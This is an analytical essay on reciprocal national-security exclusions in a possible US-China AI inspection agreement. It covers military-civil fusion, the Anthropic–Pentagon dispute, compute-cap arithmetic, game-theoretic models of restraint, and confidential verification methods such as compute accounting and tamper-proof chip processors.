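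Anthropic's treatment gives other developers a good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms. In its request for a rehearing, the company argued that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but it is probably right, because the appeals court allowed a designation that went far beyond the loss of a customer.

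### Which American developers each test would exempt

The six tests for Chinese developers give these results for the leading American ones:

| Test | American developers exempted |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | All, if the Defense Production Act counts; none, if the test requires a standing duty to help intelligence agencies |
| State backing | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Anthropic, if public funding or official approvals count; probably none, if the state must own shares |
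| Military contract | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon; Anthropic too, if past sales count |
| Defence share | Almost certainly not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic; SpaceX is less clear |
| Secret site | No whole company; probably some data centres of the large cloud companies |
| Secret activity | No whole company; only secret work, such as running models on classified networks |

Under the military-contract test, the United States could close almost all of its frontier AI industry to Chinese inspectors using contracts it has already announced. China would have to reveal secret contracts or arrange new ones to shield its own developers. If the test required a current contract, Anthropic would be more open to inspection than its main rivals because it refused the Pentagon's terms. A developer that wanted to avoid Chinese inspection would then have another reason to accept the Pentagon's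 terms.

The defence-share test has the opposite effect. A contract worth at most $200 million over two years brings in no more than $100 million a year, which could reach a quarter of revenue only for a company with annual revenue of $400 million or less. Anthropic's revenue is many times that, judging by its fear of losing billions. The classified-network agreements might be worth more, but the Pentagon has not published their value. SpaceX is harder to judge because it also launches military satellites, and its defence share depends on whether xAI and the rocket business count as one organisation.

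The effect of an exclusion for secret sites also depends on where the secret work happens. Anthropic told the court that it only supplied the model, which the Pentagon or its main contractor then ran on their own systems. If other developers do the same, most secret computing happens outside the data centres where they train their models, and the exclusion would leave those data centres open to inspection. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are more complicated because they run data centres for both military and civilian customers. An exclusion that used the definition in the Pentagon's rules for nuclear inspections, which covers any building the department uses, could exempt much of their hardware.

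### Whether the United States practises its own fusion

Some American ties closely resemble the channels Beijing uses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* found that the Defense Department had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for work with nine AI companies. The Army has sworn in technology executives, including Meta's Andrew Bosworth and Palantir's Shyam Sankar, to advise it on new technology. In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the American intelligence agencies, put about $2 million into Palantir in its early years, much as a Chinese guidance fund might. Defence money also helped to create Silicon Valley and paid for much of the early work on computing and the internet.

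Asia Times argues that the United States and China are converging, because military strength now depends on mobilising private AI companies. The Pentagon's behaviour towards Anthropic supports this, as American officials have long accused Beijing of treating Chinese companies the same way. Hegseth threatened to compel the company to serve on his terms. He cut ties instead, but told it to keep supplying the military for up to six months during the switch, and Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful.

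The government and its suppliers have a very different relationship in the United States than in China. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to choose targets, although taxpayers helped pay for it. Toh and Mullins complain that the Pentagon mostly rents its AI and struggles to oversee what it rents. They worry that companies have too much power over the military, whereas critics of China usually worry about the reverse. The United States has no equivalent of the Communist Party committees inside Chinese companies or of the Party's command of the armed forces.

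American courts can also overrule the defence secretary, as Lin did. Alibaba is suing the Pentagon in California, but no Chinese developer is publicly known to have sued the PLA in China, and a Chinese court would probably refuse to hear such a case.

This protection is incomplete. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company during an active war. The government can also still turn to the Defense Production Act. Hegseth did not use it against Anthropic, so no court in this dispute had to decide whether the government can use it to force a developer to drop its own restrictions. In a serious war, a president might use the Act much more aggressively, and judges would probably be even more reluctant to intervene. China's powers are still broader, because its mobilisation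 and security laws apply to every organisation.

American companies appear to have closer military ties than Chinese ones in the public evidence, partly because Americans can find out more. Reporters sued for the contracts, and a senator published her questions about them. Chinese companies' ties may be better hidden. In November 2025, according to Asia Times, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had given the PLA customer data and information about unpatched software flaws. Alibaba denied it, and outsiders have no contract or court file to check the allegation against.

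Developers in the two countries therefore work with the state about equally widely, at least on paper, but American developers are much freer to refuse. An exclusion based on military ties would apply either way, because a contract creates the same secrets whether the company signed it eagerly or under pressure. The freedom to refuse would matter more if a government tried to create a tie to keep inspectors out. In China, officials could assign a defence project to an unwilling developer without anyone outside hearing about it. An American developer could refuse and go to court, and Chinese diplomats could read about the dispute in the newspapers, but that safeguard would disappear if the developer was happy to help.

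## How Washington and Beijing would weigh reciprocal exclusions

Before accepting a reciprocal national security exclusion, each government would have to weigh the secrets it could protect against what the other might hide.

### Why AI is a hard case for arms control

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe trace the difference to two properties of the technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, whereas many military drones look like commercial ones. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Nuclear technology has a few important uses, while aircraft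 have many.

Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A close look is more dangerous for the host if the technology is also deeply integrated into its military and civilian economy, because inspectors who come to check one thing will see others. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but find them too dangerous to allow.

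Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea on 24 military technologies, some of which changed enough over time to count twice, making 29 cases. Five cases fell into the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no inspection system. Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish, but it is isolated from most other military activity, so states could accept inspectors. Warships are easy to recognise, so the great powers could limit them in the 1920s without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, which leaves some room for bias, but the pattern is fairly clear.

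They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. This is persuasive for limits on military AI, since inspectors might have to examine a model's inner workings to find out what it is for. It is less persuasive for limits on training runs. If the same limit applies to everyone, inspectors only need to know how large a run is, not whether the customer is a navy or a bank. But a national security exclusion brings the problem back, because somebody then has to tell military computing apart from the rest.

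Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time, as happened with rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could find Soviet launch sites, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and spacecraft. Washington asked to inspect both, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos and launching larger space rockets from separate, well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits for long-range missiles. Military-civil fusion makes military and civilian computing harder to tell apart, because it encourages the military and companies to share facilities.

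Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why the need for inspections so often prevents a deal. In their model, one state might secretly arm and its rival wants to check. If spying is not enough, the rival needs some minimum access to have a good chance of catching a violation. But access also reveals information that would help the rival in a war or an arms race, and above some maximum, the rival would do better to exploit that information than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

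The risk that inspections pose to a country depends partly on which other secrets are kept at the same site. Coe and Vaynman compare a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press reports on them with one where the military runs the sites and the government hides much else. Inspections are riskier for the second country. China is more like the second, although private companies own many of its data centres. Military-civil fusion adds to the risk by putting naval projects and chatbots in the same building.

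Iraq shows how outsiders can interpret a refusal to allow inspections. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003. A Chinese official might have an equally innocent reason for closing a data centre to inspectors, and American officials might be just as unwilling to believe it.

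Kot's account of American export controls suggests that distinguishability also depends on the country. He warns that his evidence comes from a single case and could exaggerate the contrast between American markets and Chinese state capitalism. That warning seems justified because many American developers have Pentagon contracts.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that these problems can also make one another worse. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave the other side uncertain, and its domestic critics use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the first government's fear of espionage. Better AI doesn't necessarily help, because software that is good at finding hidden training runs is also good at working out other secrets from the same data. A broad exclusion could easily start this cycle, because critics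 in both capitals could point to it as a large, unexplained gap in the agreement.

### How much computing an exclusion could hide

An excluded chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days if it averaged 40 per cent of that rate. The number of chips needed for a forbidden training run depends on the agreement's limit on training compute and on how long the run can stay hidden.

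| Training limit (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 80,000 |

The first row is the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Under it, the imaginary navy project could complete a forbidden run on its 500 chips in about two months, compared with nearly 160 years under a limit of 10²⁷. Negotiators should therefore settle the training limit before deciding how large an exclusion to allow.

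Washington and Beijing would also need to know how quickly a violation would be detected. An agreement under which a hidden training run could be detected within three months can tolerate four times as many excluded chips as one under which detection might take a year. Even with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, some exclusions would be unsafe. Fifty companies could exclude 100,000 chips between them, and if they somehow trained one model together on those chips, they would reach that limit in under ten months.

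An exclusion that is safe at first would become less so as algorithms and chips improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a model that needs 320,000 chips today would need about 12,000 in three years. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of seven. Because newer chips are also faster, an agreement should measure excluded compute in units such as H100-equivalents, and it should lower the allowance regularly as algorithms improve.

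Even then, training limits would not cover some of what excluded chips can do. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more computation to answer a question, without another training run. Two governments concerned mainly about surprise military uses might therefore want a smaller exclusion than the table implies.

### When both sides would keep their exclusions narrow

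A simple model helps show when rivals would use an exclusion sparingly. Each government chooses between a narrow exclusion that covers only its secret projects and a broad one that covers whole companies. It gains *b* if the other side's exclusion is narrow, because its inspectors can then see most of the other's computing. It loses *c* if its own exclusion is narrow, because it has to keep military work separate and may still expose something sensitive. In this example, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, which are invented numbers.

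| | Beijing claims narrowly | Beijing claims broadly |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington claims narrowly** | 2 each | Washington −1, Beijing 3 |
| **Washington claims broadly** | Washington 3, Beijing −1 | 0 each |

If the two governments chose only once, they would face a standard prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better by claiming broad exclusions whatever the other did, because it would avoid the loss of 1. Both would therefore end up with 0, although both would prefer 2.

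An inspection agreement, however, would last for many rounds. Suppose each government keeps its exclusion narrow until the other makes a broad claim, then makes broad claims in every later round. Let *w* be the weight a government gives the next round relative to this one. Restraint is worth 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2/(1 − *w*), while a broad claim is worth 3 now and nothing afterwards. Restraint is therefore at least as good if *w* is at least 1/3. In general, *w* must be at least *c*/*b*.

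If a government gives each round half the weight of the one before, restraint is worth 4 and a broad claim 3, so it would hold back. If it gives each round a quarter of the weight of the one before, restraint is worth about 2.7, so it would claim broadly. Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because if each government expects the other to claim broadly, neither gains by holding back first.

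How much a government values future cooperation depends on its patience and on the chance that the agreement will last. A government that expects its rival's next leader to abandon the agreement has little reason to hold back now. Political uncertainty might still help the two sides reach an agreement. Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies, according to the New Books Network.

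The two sides' benefits and costs are unlikely to be equal. Openness would probably have a higher cost for Beijing, for the reasons that Coe and Vaynman give. Beijing might also gain less from inspections, since it can already learn much about American developers from newspapers and court cases. If its *b* were 1.5 and its *c* were 1.2, it would hold back only if it gave the future a weight of at least 0.8, while Washington would still need only 1/3. If its cost exceeded its benefit, Beijing would prefer broad exclusions for both sides, however patient it was. American costs could also be high, because the country in the lead has more secrets worth stealing.

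Washington could compensate Beijing, perhaps by relaxing some chip restrictions. A concession that raised Beijing's payoff by 0.5 in each round and reduced Washington's by the same amount would lower Beijing's required weight from 0.8 to 0.6 and raise Washington's from 1/3 to 1/2. Both might accept that. But chips would be awkward compensation, because each one Washington let China buy would add to the computing power that inspectors had to track.

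Hidden stretching is a more serious problem. In the model so far, each government notices a broad claim at once, but a company could quietly run civilian work on chips that its government had excluded for the navy. If the other side has a chance *p* of noticing in each round, the required weight becomes *c*/(*c* + *p*(*b* − *c*)). With the original numbers, it rises from 1/3 when discovery is certain to 1/2 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.83 when *p* is 0.1. Military-civil fusion lowers the chance of discovery because it gives nearly any Chinese company a plausible reason to have some military work.

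Honest governments would also face false accusations. If inspectors wrongly concluded once every ten years that a narrow exclusion was broad, and the other side retaliated permanently, the agreement would last only about ten years on average. Milder responses would be better at first, and Daley suggests starting with extra inspections or suspending some trade benefits.

Restraint is hardest to maintain if one violation could be decisive. If a government that alone made a broad claim could also train a secret model that gave it a military advantage worth 7, the required weight would rise from 1/3 to 0.8. If the advantage were permanent, the victim might have no useful way to retaliate. Daley accepts that a country expecting such a lead would have little reason to join even an agreement that only required each side to declare its large training runs.

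### What the two sides have said about verification

American sceptics doubt that Beijing would comply with an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants an agreement because it is behind in AI, and would use one to slow the United States while cheating on it. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They want Washington to deny China advanced technology and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

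They state Beijing's intention to cheat as a fact, but most of their historical evidence concerns Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. China's record is more mixed than they suggest, since it has admitted hundreds of chemical weapons inspections. Their better argument is that American courts would generally make companies obey the agreement, whereas the Communist Party could make sure that Chinese companies did not. In the model, Beijing would therefore be more likely to notice Washington stretching its exclusion than Washington would be to notice Beijing doing the same. If Beijing had a one in two chance of noticing and Washington had one in ten, Washington would need a weight of only 0.5 to hold back, but Beijing would need 0.83.

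The Trump administration is willing to talk but wary of international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A deal between two governments might not fit that description, but a permanent inspectorate with authority over American data centres probably would.

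Chinese officials speak more favorably about rules but have said little about inspections. At an international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, the Chinese delegate, Li Chijiang, called for weapons to remain under human control. He also promised that China would avoid an AI arms race and keep its policies transparent, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Transparent policies would show outsiders what China plans to do but not how many chips it has. Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed a declaration on the responsible use of military AI, but China and the United States did not.

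Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run newspaper Beijing Daily, explained why neither country had signed. He wrote that military AI involves sensitive defence secrets, which make any rules very hard to verify, and that each country fears the other would break its promises, a situation he called a prisoner's dilemma. Jin also argued that China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop its own military AI. His article is not an official statement, and its account of American motives is hostile, but his view of verification is close to that of the American sceptics.

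Dodge and Hochberg think that being behind the United States makes Beijing keen on arms control, while Jin thinks it makes Beijing cautious. Both could be partly right, because a country that is behind would welcome limits that slow the leader but oppose any that freeze the gap. If so, Beijing might accept a limit on very large training runs, which American companies are better placed to carry out, and still insist on a generous exclusion for the PLA.

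Promises about conduct avoid many of these difficulties. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to regulate how armies use AI than what they possess. One example is the understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions, which AsiaOne reported after the Shenzhen meeting. It involves no inspections, so it needs no exclusion. But the other side might discover a violation only after an attack.

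### Separate buildings and a national cap

If Washington and Beijing wanted inspections, each could try to put its secret military computing in dedicated buildings and promise that commercial data centres contained none. Inspectors would then have a much simpler rule to apply, and their visits to a chatbot company would put fewer military secrets at risk.

Chinese law already requires separate machines for classified work. But separate buildings would cost more and conflict with the main purpose of fusion, which is to let the PLA use civilian facilities. China promises more sharing in its current five-year plan. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have a similar problem wherever they serve military and civilian customers from one site.

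Separating the military buildings would not reveal what happened inside them, so the agreement would also need a national cap on excluded compute. Under a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, for instance, each country might exclude the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, which would need about four years to reach the limit. But after two years of the efficiency gains that Scher and colleagues describe, the same chips could train an equally capable model in a little over five months, so the cap would have to fall over time.

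A cap on excluded chips would handle military-civil fusion better than a definition of "military company" could. Beijing could exclude a naval institute, a university or part of Alibaba, and Washington would not need to argue about which of them was really military. Any chips Beijing excluded under a false claim would count against the cap, leaving it fewer to protect real secrets. The Pentagon would face the same constraint.

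The cap would be of little use under the strictest agreements. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a country could safely exclude fewer than 80 chips if a hidden run might last a year, too few even for the 500-chip navy project. Inspectors would also have to know each country's total number of chips, because a government could otherwise exclude 20,000 and hide 50,000 more. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. For chips that China makes itself, this would mean monitoring Chinese factories, which Beijing might consider nearly as sensitive as the data centres.

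### Checking what an exclusion hides

Managed access could let inspectors count chips and examine cables in an excluded building, but the two governments would still have to decide how many visits to allow. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no measurement could determine whether three visits were enough. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

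Daley uses this episode to argue that governments decide politically how much doubt to accept. The model gives some idea of how much the difference between three and seven visits could matter. Suppose each country had 20 excluded sites, one of them was hiding civilian work, and any visit to that site would expose it. Three random visits a year would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it, so a government would need to place a weight of about 0.77 on the future to comply. Seven visits would raise the chance to 35 per cent and lower the required weight to about 0.59. A patient government might comply under either arrangement, while a less patient one would do so only with seven visits.

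If inspectors doubted an exclusion, someone would have to review it. The reviewer could check whether the state had declared the exclusion before the inspection request, whether the chips were on a separate network and whether they fitted within the cap, all without revealing what the navy was doing. These checks would also give an honest government a way to dispel suspicion, which it would not have if inspectors just had to leave.

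Neither government would readily let an outsider overrule it on defence, so the reviewer would probably be a joint commission. A commission with equal numbers from each side could easily deadlock, and the agreement would need to state what happens to a disputed exclusion when it does. If the exclusion stood, each government would in effect be judging its own claims. If it lapsed, the PLA and the Pentagon would probably refuse to sign. As a compromise, the exclusion could stand but its chips would count twice against the national cap. A government could then still protect an urgent secret by using more of its allowance, but one that claimed exclusions dishonestly would soon run out.

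The most attractive remedy would be a check that confirmed only that the excluded chips had not carried out a forbidden run. In Coe and Vaynman's model, some deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing useful, however tempting cheating is. Real governments have other reasons to refuse, but the result shows why confidential checks could help more than sending more inspectors.

One method is *compute accounting*, in which the operator uses its records to show that too little chip time is unexplained for a forbidden run. If the navy had 2,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 16 per cent of their time over 90 days, so the navy would have to account for more than 84 per cent. Inspectors could test the records by rerunning some of the jobs in a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak. The navy would have to send secret code to that data centre, which Scher and Thiergart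 think would be very hard to create.

Another method would attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that destroyed the processor if anyone tampered with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only the result. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Any such device would have to withstand attacks by the monitored country's intelligence services, which would have plenty of time and work in a building their own country owned.

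Confidential checks suit military-civil fusion well because they work the same way whoever owns the chips. An inspector would not need to know whether iFlytek was a military company, only whether its excluded chips had passed. But even very limited answers can reveal something over time. Regular reports on how busy the navy's chips were might show when the navy was preparing an exercise, particularly if analysts combined them with satellite images and power data. A yes-or-no answer every few months would reveal much less, but would give less warning of a violation.

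Daley wants engineers to measure these leaks before governments rely on the checks. He notes that recent research has reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a determined state. He points out that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods for the nuclear test ban, much of that time before governments had agreed on a treaty. AI is changing too quickly for that, so he proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

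American and Chinese engineers could run such a test without either country opening a real military site. Each team would give a few hundred chips an invented secret job and invite the other team to check them for a forbidden training run. Afterwards, the visitors would write down everything they had learned about the secret job.
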